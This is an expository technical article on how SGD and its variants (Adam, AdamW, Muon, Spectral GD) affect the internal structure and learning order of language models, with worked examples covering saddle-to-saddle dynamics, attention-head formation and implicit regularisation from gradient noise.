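# How stochastic gradient descent and its variants shape the internal structure of language models

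## Update rules, transformers and what counts as internal structure

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. Training starts with the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, set to random values. At each step the computer draws a small random sample of the data, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error on that sample, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The idea goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951, and most methods used today are variants of it.

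A large language model has billions of weights, and many different settings of them predict text about equally well. Which setting training reaches depends on the data, the architecture, the random starting weights and the optimiser, the rule that turns error measurements into weight changes. Researchers have therefore asked how much the optimiser influences a model's internal structure, meaning which properties of text the model represents, which of its parts work together, and in what order these develop.

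Developers do not train large language models with plain SGD, the simplest version of the rule. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the optimisers that developers of prominent language models have disclosed, and all are variants of Adam, AdamW or Muon, though many developers disclose nothing. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves plain SGD out of its language experiments because it does not train GPT-style models effectively. Later work connects SGD's slowness on these models with the many rare tokens in text. A theorem about plain SGD may still be informative about large language models, but someone has to show that it carries over.

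### From the loss to a step

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training loss is the average surprise at the token that did come next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $N$ is the number of predictions. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half pays $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for that prediction, and one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred pays about 4.6.

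Computing this loss over the whole training text at every step would cost far too much, so each step uses a minibatch, a small random selection of passages. The gradient is the list of slopes of the minibatch loss, one for each weight. Most weights in a language model sit in matrices. For a weight matrix $W_t$ at step $t$ the gradient is a matrix $G_t$ of the same shape, and plain SGD subtracts a small multiple of it:

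$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t G_t.$$

The number $\eta_t$ is the step size, or learning rate. Practitioners often add momentum, which replaces $G_t$ with a running average of recent gradients, $M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) G_t$. Momentum smooths minibatch noise but does not rescale the slopes relative to one another.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba proposed in 2014, keeps a second running average as well, this one of squared slopes. With $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, it is $V_t = (1-\beta_2)\,(G_t \odot G_t) + \beta_2 V_{t-1}$. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them to $\hat M_t = M_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat V_t = V_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. The update is then

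$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t} + \epsilon},$$

with the division and the root again entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign and size for many steps moves by about $\eta_t$ each time, however small that gradient is. A weight whose gradient keeps flipping sign hardly moves.

AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. It multiplies $W_t$ by $1 - \eta_t\lambda$ before subtracting Adam's step. Because the decay is not divided by $\sqrt{\hat V_t}$, it shrinks every weight by the same proportion.

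Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the matrix as a whole. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, $M_t = U_t \Sigma_t V_t^\top$. (This $V_t$ has nothing to do with Adam's.) The columns of $V_t$ are perpendicular input directions, the columns of $U_t$ are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_t$ holds the singular values, which give the strength of the matrix along each pair. Muon keeps the directions and throws the strengths away:

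$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t U_t V_t^\top.$$

### One step by hand

Suppose the first gradient of a run, for a small 2-by-2 weight matrix, is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $G$ by the vector $(1,1)$ gives $(4,4)$, and multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(2,-2)$. Its singular values are therefore 4 and 2, so the data produce a gradient twice as large along $(1,1)$ as along $(1,-1)$.

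Plain SGD steps along $G$ itself and keeps that ratio. Adam has no earlier gradients to average yet, so $\hat M = G$ and $\hat V = G \odot G$, and dividing each entry by its absolute value leaves only its sign. All four signs are positive, so the result is the all-ones matrix. This rank-one matrix sends $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ to zero, so the step loses the weaker direction. Muon's exact rule replaces the singular values 4 and 2 with 1 and 1. Because $G$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, $U$ and $V$ coincide and $UV^\top$ is the identity matrix.

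| Rule | Matrix that the step subtracts, times $\eta$ | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$ | 4 | 2 |
| Adam, no averaging | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | 2 | 0 |
| Muon, exact | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1 | 1 |

Whether Adam loses the weaker direction depends on the coordinate axes used to represent the weights. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, Adam's step for the same gradient would also be the identity matrix.

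In practice Muon only approximates the last row of the table. A singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so implementations use the Newton–Schulz iteration. They scale the matrix down until its singular values lie between 0 and 1, then apply a polynomial several times to push each singular value $s$ towards 1. The usual polynomial is $3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$, but *Convergence of Practical Muon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it maps 1 to 0.701. On the matrix above, the usual five rounds turn the two singular values into about 0.69 and 1.11, so the direction with the weaker gradient gets the larger step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a fix that runs eight rounds with these coefficients and then two with $2s - 1.5\,s^3 + 0.5\,s^5$, which maps 1 to itself. These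 ten rounds bring both singular values in the example to 1.00.

Changing the update rule can change where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. Dereich and colleagues prove this for a problem with only one best answer. The loss is the squared distance between the parameters and a random data point that takes one of two distinct values, so the best parameters are the mean of the data. Plain SGD with suitably shrinking steps converges to the mean, but Adam does so only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which here means that the two values are equally likely. Suppose a data point is 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise. The mean is 0.1, but an optimiser that uses only the gradient's sign takes nine steps towards 0 for every step towards 1, so it drifts to 0. Adam's averaging greatly weakens this effect. The remaining error is proportional to $(1-\beta_2)/M$, where $M$ is the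 minibatch size, and with the common values $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $M = 32$ that factor is 1/640. The displacement is therefore probably slight in most practice, and the larger effects have to come from problems with many good answers.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. That vector starts the residual stream: a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Writing $h$ for the residual stream at one position, a typical layer does

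$$h \leftarrow h + \text{attention}(h, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{feed-forward}(h).$$

After the last layer, an output matrix (also called the prediction head or language-model head) turns $h$ into a score for every token, and these scores are converted into the probabilities used in the loss.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head uses its own three weight matrices to compute three vectors from the residual stream vector $h$: a query $W_Q h$, a key $W_K h$ and a value $W_V h$. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the keys at the current and earlier positions, converts these scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, and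 adds it to the stream.

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. (Many recent models split it into a large number of alternative "experts" and use a few of them for each token.)

Language models are trained with several different optimisers. Among older models, Dereich and colleagues list Adam as the optimiser for GPT-3 and AdamW for DeepSeek-V3, both with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Muon has since spread quickly. *On MUON optimization* (2026) finds that Muon and its variants are overrepresented, compared with AdamW, among the most capable models with a disclosed optimiser. Ruan and colleagues list Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek's 2026 models as production-scale uses of Muon; Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 used a variant named MuonClip.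 Wang and colleagues report that the largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

None of these developers applies Muon to everything. DeepSeek followed the usual division in DeepSeek-V4, using Muon for most modules and AdamW for the embedding matrix, the prediction head, the scaling weights of the normalisation layers and some biases and gates. The reasons are partly practical, and *MuonIO* (2026) notes that theory does not fully explain why the embedding and the output head need different treatment. A hidden matrix receives a dense vector as input, whereas an embedding matrix works as a lookup table, since its input amounts to a single 1 among zeros, which picks out one row. An argument about how a matrix stretches arbitrary vectors therefore applies less directly to the embedding.

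For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek replaced Adam for the embedding matrix and the prediction head, mainly to save memory, since Adam must store $V_t$ for every weight. The new rule alternately rescales the rows and columns of the averaged gradient until each token and each coordinate of the hidden vector gets an update of about the same typical size. In the worked example, all rows and columns already have equal size, so this rule would keep the direction of plain SGD. DeepSeek reports that the new rule outperformed Adam. The same model uses head-wise Muon, which splits the query and key matrices into one block per attention head and orthogonalises each block separately. This prevents a head with strong gradients from affecting the updates to other heads, as happens in ordinary Muon because all heads in a layer share one set of singular directions. DeepSeek says that head-wise Muon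 outperforms ordinary Muon and that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 support this finding.

AdamW usually trains the embeddings and the output head even when Muon trains the hidden matrices, so comparing standard Muon with AdamW mostly means comparing how the two treat hidden matrices.

### Features, circuits and effective rank

Researchers describe a model's internal structure at a higher level than its weights and activations (the vectors a network computes on a given input). The central notion is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. A feature often, though not necessarily always, corresponds to a direction in activation space. If $v$ is a direction for "this text is in French" and $h$ is an activation vector, the dot product $h \cdot v$ is large on French text and small elsewhere, and a later layer can compute this dot product with one row of a weight matrix.

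A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. If a story mentions "Orla Quist" once and "Orla" appears again a page later, an induction head raises the probability that "Quist" comes next, even if the name never appeared in the training data.

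In its usual form, the circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. At every position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, so the position of "Quist" carries the information that "Orla" came before it. At the second "Orla", the induction head in the later layer forms a query for positions preceded by "Orla", matches it to the key at "Quist", and copies "Quist" towards the output. The earlier head must write its information along directions that the later head's key matrix reads, so the circuit exists only if training has brought the two heads' weights into agreement.

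Some of the evidence about optimisers concerns neither particular features nor circuits but overall geometry, and for that the common measure is effective rank: the number of directions over which a matrix, or a set of activations, spreads its variance. Ordinary rank counts every direction with a singular value above zero, even a minute one. Effective rank weighs them. A widely used version takes the singular values $\sigma_i$, turns them into shares $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, and computes

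$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

If four singular values are equal, each share is 1/4 and the effective rank is 4. If they are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the effective rank is 1.18, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Some researchers use shares of the squared singular values, or a different formula for the spread, so values from different papers are not always comparable. To measure representations, researchers stack a layer's activations on many examples into one matrix and compute its effective rank.

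In the worked step, the gradient has an effective rank of 1.89, Adam's all-ones matrix has 1, and Muon's identity matrix has 2. Weights trained with Adam can still have high rank, because a training run adds up many thousands of steps, and rank-one steps in different directions can add up to a full-rank matrix. Experiments are needed to show whether the difference in single steps persists in the finished model.

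### Many weights, one function

Consider two successive layers with no nonlinear function between them, so that the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, multiply the first layer by it and the second by its inverse:

$$(W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

Every weight may have changed, but the output is the same for every input. A nonlinear function between the layers reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. One can still reorder the units of a hidden layer if one reorders the next layer's weights to match. If the function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, one can also double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it. In the basic attention head described above, the score depends on the query and key weights only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so one can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by the transpose of its inverse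 without changing the score, much as in the linear case.

Two such networks compute the same function, but a single optimiser step can make their functions differ, by an amount that depends on the update rule. For example, take a network with output $w_2 w_1 x$ and a loss of $\tfrac12 (w_2 w_1 - 2)^2$ at $x = 1$. The settings $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10,\ w_2 = 0.1$ both give an output of 1. One step of plain SGD with a step size of 0.01 moves the first network's output to 1.02 and the second's to 2.00, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Adam's first step, with the same step size, moves them to 1.02 and 1.10.

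This freedom also limits what geometry can prove. In the linear case, $A$ could stretch one hidden direction a hundredfold and sharply change the effective rank of the activations without changing what the network computes. A difference in effective rank between two trained models may therefore go with a difference in what they compute, but does not prove one.

Networks can also reach the same training loss while computing different functions, because the loss measures their predictions only on the training text. If "Orla Quist" appears often in the training data, a network can memorize that "Quist" follows "Orla", or it can form an induction head, and both may predict equally well on those passages. In a story about somebody new, only the induction head still predicts the right surname when the name is repeated.

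## Theory: the order in which features and attention heads are learned

The optimiser can also affect the order in which a network learns the parts of a solution. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives this order for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them, so that its output for an input $x$ is $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two layers is still nonlinear because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the other.

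### One component at a time

Let the loss be half the average squared error, and suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. The data then matter only through the matrix $C$, the average of $yx^\top$ over inputs $x$ and targets $y$, and the loss is lowest when $W_2W_1=C$. If the steps are very small and use all the data, gradient descent approaches a smooth motion called gradient flow:

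$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top(C-W_2W_1),\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=(C-W_2W_1)W_1^\top.$$

Time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The singular value decomposition of $C$ splits the task into components. Each has an input direction, an output direction and a strength $s$, and is the nearest thing in this model to a feature. Now suppose that the weights line up with the components, so that each component has a hidden direction to itself. (The technical term is that the matrices are jointly diagonalisable.) The matrix equations then fall apart into a separate pair for each component. With $a$ for the weight from the input direction into the hidden layer and $b$ for the weight from there to the output direction,

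$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

These two equations keep $a^2-b^2$ constant. If both weights start tiny, they therefore stay nearly equal in size, and one can set $a=b$, which is what "balanced weights" means. The network's current strength for the component is $u=ab$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)=2u\,(s-u).$$

While $u$ is small it grows exponentially at rate $2s$, so a component four times as strong has an exponent four times as large. Starting from $u_0$, it reaches half its target at

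$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

For a concrete case, take

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which has strength 4 along $(1,1)$ and strength 1 along $(1,-1)$, and start both components at $u=0.0001$. The strong one reaches half its target at $t=1.32$ and the weak one at $t=4.61$. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is 1,325 steps against 4,605. When the strong component is halfway, the weak one has reached only 0.0014.

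The loss drops from 8.5 to about 0.5 as the network fits the strong component, stays there for a while, and then drops to zero. During this plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where every slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. From there, the loss falls if $a$ and $b$ for the weak component grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. The slopes near the saddle are tiny, so the weights take a long time to leave. Gradient descent eventually escapes because the only local minima on this loss surface are the best solutions. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning.

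The stages are more distinct when the starting size is smaller. With $u_0=10^{-8}$ the two half-times are 2.48 and 9.21, and with $u_0=0.1$ they are 0.46 and 1.10. In the second case, the weak component has reached 22 per cent of its final value when the strong one is halfway, and the loss curve has no real plateau.

Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations with 32 inputs and 1,000 output properties generated from a branching tree. It matched linear networks with small random starting weights fairly well, even though those weights were not initially aligned with the components. A network with a nonlinear (tanh) hidden layer also roughly followed the predicted curves, but they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

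### The same network under Spectral GD

Spectral GD is a simplified Muon, without momentum and with exact orthogonalisation. In the network above, the gradient for the first layer has size $b(s-u)$ along each component. Orthogonalisation replaces that size with 1 for every component the network has not yet fitted, and it does the same in the second layer. Both $a$ and $b$ then grow at unit speed, whatever the strength:

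$$u(t)=\min\big((\sqrt{u_0}+t)^2,\;s\big).$$

| Time to reach | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of target, gradient descent | 1.32 | 4.61 |
| 99% of target, gradient descent | 1.90 | 6.90 |
| Half of target, Spectral GD | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 99% of target, Spectral GD | 1.98 | 0.98 |

The order reverses, since both components grow together and the weak one finishes first because it has less far to grow. Times are comparable only within a single update rule, because the two rules use their learning rates differently and changing the rate could make either one faster.

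Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, proved that Spectral GD learns all principal components at equal rates, for linear and bilinear (two-layer) models on a mixture of Gaussian clusters. They regard this as an advantage when some classes are rare. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, prove a version for infinitesimal initial weights, where each component's strength grows as $\min(t^2,s)$ and reaches its final value $s$ in a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, against $1/s$ for gradient flow. They are more worried about the drawbacks of this speed. Plain gradient descent passes near a series of saddle points, which are simpler solutions of rank one, then rank two and so on. This is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simpler functions first. Spectral GD passes near none of these saddle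 points. Whether this harms generalisation is an empirical question, which the paper explores in small experiments.

Orthogonalisation gives a component a full-size step even when it is nearly fitted and its remaining error is tiny. The weights therefore overshoot the target and oscillate around it, which the formula does not show. Dragutinović and colleagues saw these oscillations in simulation, and adding momentum did not remove them.

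Adam is harder to classify because its behavior depends on the coordinate axes. Theorists often replace it with sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that Adam loses the simplicity bias too, because sign descent behaves exactly like Spectral GD on a diagonal linear network. That conclusion seems too general. In the example above, the components lie at 45 degrees to the axes. If both layers start at 0.01 times the identity matrix, sign descent moves only along $(1,1)$, like Adam's first step in the earlier 2-by-2 example. By about $t=1$ it has fitted the strong component almost completely, while the weak one is still at 0.0001. If the axes are rotated to match the components, sign descent grows both together.

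### Attention heads in the linear model

The same mathematics describes attention without the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained this linear attention on in-context regression. Each input sequence contains $N$ examples $(x_n,y_n)$ with $y_n=w^\top x_n$, followed by a query $x_q$, and the model must predict $w^\top x_q$. The vector $w$ is new in every sequence, so the model has to infer it from that sequence's examples.

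In the simplest version each of $H$ heads has one key vector $k_i$, one query vector $q_i$ and a single number $v_i$ as its value weight. The prediction is

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{H}v_i\,(\beta^\top k_i)(q_i^\top x_q),\qquad \beta=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_nx_n.$$

Let $\Lambda$ be the covariance matrix of the $x$ vectors. With many examples, $\beta$ comes close to $\Lambda w$, so the prediction is right if the heads' matrices $v_ik_iq_i^\top$ add up to $\Lambda^{-1}$. Each head can supply only a rank-one matrix, so the model needs at least as many heads as $x$ has dimensions to reach this sum.

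When the initial weights are small, these heads grow one after another under gradient flow. The first to grow aligns its key and query with the leading eigenvector of $\Lambda$, the direction in which the inputs vary most. Its growth removes the error in that direction, so the remaining gradient pushes the next head towards the second eigenvector. Random differences in the initial weights determine which head learns which eigenvector. In $D$ dimensions, the gradient vanishes at $2^D$ functions, one for each subset of the eigenvectors, and training visits $D+1$ of them.

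Zhang and colleagues simulated a case with four heads, 31 examples per sequence and eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula gives successive loss levels of 1.00, 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14, and the simulated loss curves levelled off at these values. The intermediate models carry out principal component regression. After the second drop, for instance, the model predicts using only the part of the query that lies along the first two principal components.

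The waits are longer than in the two-layer network because a head's output is a product of three weights. In a growing head the value weight and the lengths of the key and query stay equal, and for long sequences their common size $v$ obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\lambda^2v^2-\lambda^3v^5,$$

where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue of the head's direction. Near zero only the first term matters. A head that starts at size $\epsilon$ then waits for about $1/(\lambda^2\epsilon)$, whereas in the two-layer network the wait grows only with the logarithm of the starting size.

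The parameterization of the attention head matters as much as the data. Theorists often merge the key and query matrices into one. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss of the merged model has a single plateau and a single drop, although the model can represent the same functions as one with separate matrices and converges to the same solution. The merged model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one output. The matrix $C$ of such a network is a single row, so the network has only one component to learn.

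Each head in a real transformer keeps keys and queries separate but has many key-query pairs. In an eight-dimensional version of the task, one pair per head gave eight plateaus, two pairs gave four conspicuous ones, and four pairs gave two. All pairs in a head share its value weight. Once that weight has grown, it enlarges the gradients of the remaining pairs, which are then learned quickly. Learning therefore proceeds roughly head by head, with several components learned in each burst.

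### All heads together

Dragutinović and colleagues put Spectral GD into the same model. They stack the heads' keys into one matrix and the queries into another, place the value weights on the diagonal of a third, and orthogonalise the gradient of each. If every head starts aligned with its own eigenvector, orthogonalisation again sets all the growth rates to one. For long sequences

$$v_j(t)=\min\big(t,\;\lambda_j^{-1/3}\big).$$

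With the eigenvalues from the four-head example and a starting size of 0.01, gradient flow takes the following times to learn each head.

| Eigenvalue | Gradient flow, about $1/(\lambda^2\epsilon)$ | Spectral GD, $\lambda^{-1/3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 625 | 1.36 |
| 0.3 | 1,111 | 1.49 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 1.71 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2.15 |

Under gradient flow, the last head takes 16 times as long to learn as the first. Under Spectral GD, it takes 1.6 times as long, so the separation in time nearly disappears. The order does not reverse in this case, because a direction with little variance needs a larger weight (the target is $1/\lambda$), which has further to grow.

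The alignment assumption is harder to justify for Spectral GD than for gradient flow. Under gradient flow, small random weights turn towards the leading eigenvector by themselves, since growth is fastest there. Spectral GD has no fastest direction, and each head can grow along several eigenvectors at once. Dragutinović and colleagues have no proof for this case and rely on simulations, in which all heads still grew at the same time. One simulation used 20 heads on a task with only two dimensions. Gradient descent activated as many heads as the task required and left the others near zero, while Spectral GD activated all 20. This result is more relevant to internal structure, because the two models solve the same task but distribute the computation differently across their heads.

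Head-wise Muon, which orthogonalises each head's block separately, would not restore the old order in the aligned case. Each head's gradient in that case points along a single eigenvector, so normalising the heads separately also makes them all grow at unit speed. Head-wise and standard Muon could differ when heads overlap, which the theorem does not cover.

### Gradual rank increase in transformers

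*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that covers nonlinear networks. The theorem allows softmax attention, several layers and smooth feed-forward functions, but it assumes that all the attention matrices are diagonal and that training changes only those matrices. The output then depends on the attention weights through products of pairs, $u_iv_i$, much as it depended on $ab$ above. If all these weights start at a small size $\alpha$, each pair grows exponentially at a rate set by the current gradient, and the pair with the largest gradient grows large first, after a time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$. The weights settle at a new saddle, the gradients of all other pairs change, and the process repeats. In each stage, at most one head changes rank, and the rank of either its query-key product or its value-output product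 increases by at most one.

The gradients change after every stage, so what the network learns first influences what it learns next. This doesn't happen in the whitened linear network, because its components grow independently.

Softmax also changes the order in which a head's weights are learned. If queries or keys are zero, a linear head outputs zero, but a softmax head still averages all positions equally, so its value and output weights can begin to learn. Consistent with this, *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that when weights start at a small scale $\epsilon$, the query and key matrices stay near their initial size while the model's other weight matrices condense onto a rank-one structure within a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

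Boix-Adserà and colleagues also dropped the assumptions and used Adam to train ordinary vision transformers on image datasets and GPT-2 on the text collection Wikitext-103. For each attention head, they measured the stable rank of the change in the query-key and value-output products since the start of training. Stable rank, another smooth version of rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training and ended low compared with the rank of the starting matrices. Smaller starting weights gave lower ranks, and runs with SGD showed a similar gradual rise.

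It is unclear how strongly this result supports the theory. A slowly rising average over many heads is weaker evidence than a series of separate jumps, and the result applies to the change in the weights, not to the trained matrices themselves, which still contain their high-rank random initialization. The result is, however, evidence against treating Adam as Spectral GD. In the two-component example, the effective rank under Spectral GD starts at 2 and ends at 1.65, while under gradient descent it stays near 1 during the plateau and then rises to 1.65. The Adam-trained transformers look more like gradient descent in this respect.

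### Assumptions that language models break

The plateaus result from assuming small initialisation, which language models only partly satisfy. Zhang and colleagues found that larger starting weights shorten every plateau, and that with the largest weights they tried, a smooth exponential decline replaces the steps. They place practical initialisations somewhere between these extremes. The gradual rank increase in GPT-2 at the default initialisation scale suggests that some of the effect remains, but without distinct stages.

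Real attention is not linear, because it uses a softmax. When Zhang and colleagues put the softmax back into their small model, the loss still dropped several times with separate keys and queries, and once with merged ones. However, in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024), which analyses gradient flow for several regression tasks at once, each head slowly selects one task during a warm-up, and then the loss falls suddenly around a single threshold time. Heads can therefore specialise without forming one after another.

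The weight matrices of a language model need not be jointly diagonalisable. Heads read overlapping directions of the residual stream, and the feed-forward layers and normalisation, which the linear-attention theorems leave out, mix those directions further. The exact formulas also use squared error, whereas language models use logarithmic loss, under which weights may keep growing without reaching a finite solution. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover this case.

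Last, the theorems describe parameters moving smoothly along gradients computed from all the data, without minibatch noise or momentum. The larger problem for the head-by-head result is its update rule, because developers do not train large language models with plain SGD. The theorem that heads are learned simultaneously under spectral GD is closer to current practice, because Muon updates hidden matrices in a similar way, but it depends more on the alignment assumption. Abrupt stages have appeared in real training runs with Adam, and saddle-to-saddle learning is one possible explanation.

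## Theory: how gradient noise chooses among solutions with equal loss

In the two-layer linear network of the previous section, any weights with $ab=s$ fit a component of strength $s$ equally well. Because gradient flow keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, the starting weights alone determine which of these solutions it reaches. Actual training takes finite steps, which changes the result. If the loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$, one step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta b(s-ab)$ to $a$ and $\eta a(s-ab)$ to $b$. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

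$$a_{\text{new}}^2-b_{\text{new}}^2=(a^2-b^2)\big(1-\eta^2(s-ab)^2\big).$$

Every small step with a nonzero error therefore brings the two weights slightly closer in size. Once $ab=s$, the error is zero and the weights stop moving. But if the data are noisy, so that $s$ varies randomly between minibatches, the error keeps returning and the weights drift along the curve of best solutions until $a^2=b^2$.

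### The modified loss

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, used backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics, to derive a general rule for the effect of finite steps. This involves finding a slightly different loss whose gradient flow stays close to the points that gradient descent visits on the original loss.

Let $g$ be the gradient at $\theta$ and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Gradient flow that starts at $\theta$ and runs for time $\eta$ reaches

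$$\theta-\eta g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}Hg+\dots$$

The $\eta^2$ term appears because the slope changes along the way. A gradient descent step uses the initial slope throughout and lands on $\theta-\eta g$. Now add a small term $\eta R(\theta)$ to the loss. This shifts the flow by $-\eta^2\nabla R$, which cancels the unwanted term if $\nabla R=\tfrac12Hg$. Since the gradient of $\|g\|^2$ is $2Hg$, the right choice is $R=\tfrac14\|g\|^2$, and the modified loss is

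$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2.$$

Gradient flow on this modified loss differs from a gradient descent step by an amount of order $\eta^3$, compared with $\eta^2$ for flow on the original loss. On a parabola with curvature 10 and a step size of 0.01, a gradient descent step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.9. Gradient flow multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

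Gradient descent thus behaves as if the loss included a penalty on large gradients, an effect Barrett and Dherin call implicit gradient regularisation. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so adding it doesn't change which solutions minimise the loss. It does change the path training takes, and when a network has many such solutions, the path determines which one training reaches.

Their theory covers gradients computed from all the data. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to minibatches. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, apply the correction to the loss $\ell_{\mathcal B}$ of one minibatch and then average over minibatches, which gives what they call the entropic loss:

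$$F(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell_{\mathcal B}(\theta)\|^2.$$

With $B$ independent examples per minibatch, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example, the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell_{\mathcal B}\|^2=\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac1B\,\mathbb E\|\nabla\ell-\nabla L\|^2.$$

The last part measures how much the gradient varies across single examples. At a best solution these gradients average to zero, but each can still be large, and their typical size can differ between best solutions. The entropic loss therefore predicts that training ends at the best solutions where the gradient varies least.

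Ziyin and colleagues show that, without weight decay, all layers of a ReLU network have the same expected squared gradient at a minimum of the entropic loss. Weight decay alone would instead give all layers the same sum of squared weights, and the two effects together lead to a compromise between these conditions. The query and key matrices of an attention head act only through their product, and the theory requires a more detailed match between their gradients.

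### Learning to copy the input

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) test the entropic loss on a problem whose best solutions are all known. Their network has two layers with residual connections and no nonlinearity, so it computes $(I+W_2)(I+W_1)x$. The target is a noisy copy of the input, $y=x+z$, where the noise $z$ is independent of $x$ and has mean zero, and every step uses fresh data. The best prediction is $x$, which the network outputs whenever $P_2P_1=I$, where $P_1=I+W_1$ and $P_2=I+W_2$ are the full maps that the two layers apply. Setting both weight matrices to zero is one of many solutions.

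In one dimension the layers are two numbers, $a=1+w_1$ and $b=1+w_2$, and the best solutions form the hyperbola $ab=1$. The loss on one example is $(y-abx)^2$. On the hyperbola the prediction error is just the noise, so the two slopes are $-2zbx$ and $-2zax$. If $x$ and $z$ have variance one, the expected squared gradient is

$$4(a^2+b^2)=4\Big(a^2+\frac1{a^2}\Big).$$

At $a=2$, $b=0.5$ this is 17. Its lowest value is 8, at $a^2=1$. Since $ab=1$, $a$ and $b$ are then both 1 or both −1. Arditi and colleagues' runs fell quickly onto the hyperbola $ab=1$, drifted slowly along it, and settled at one of these two points, depending on where they started.

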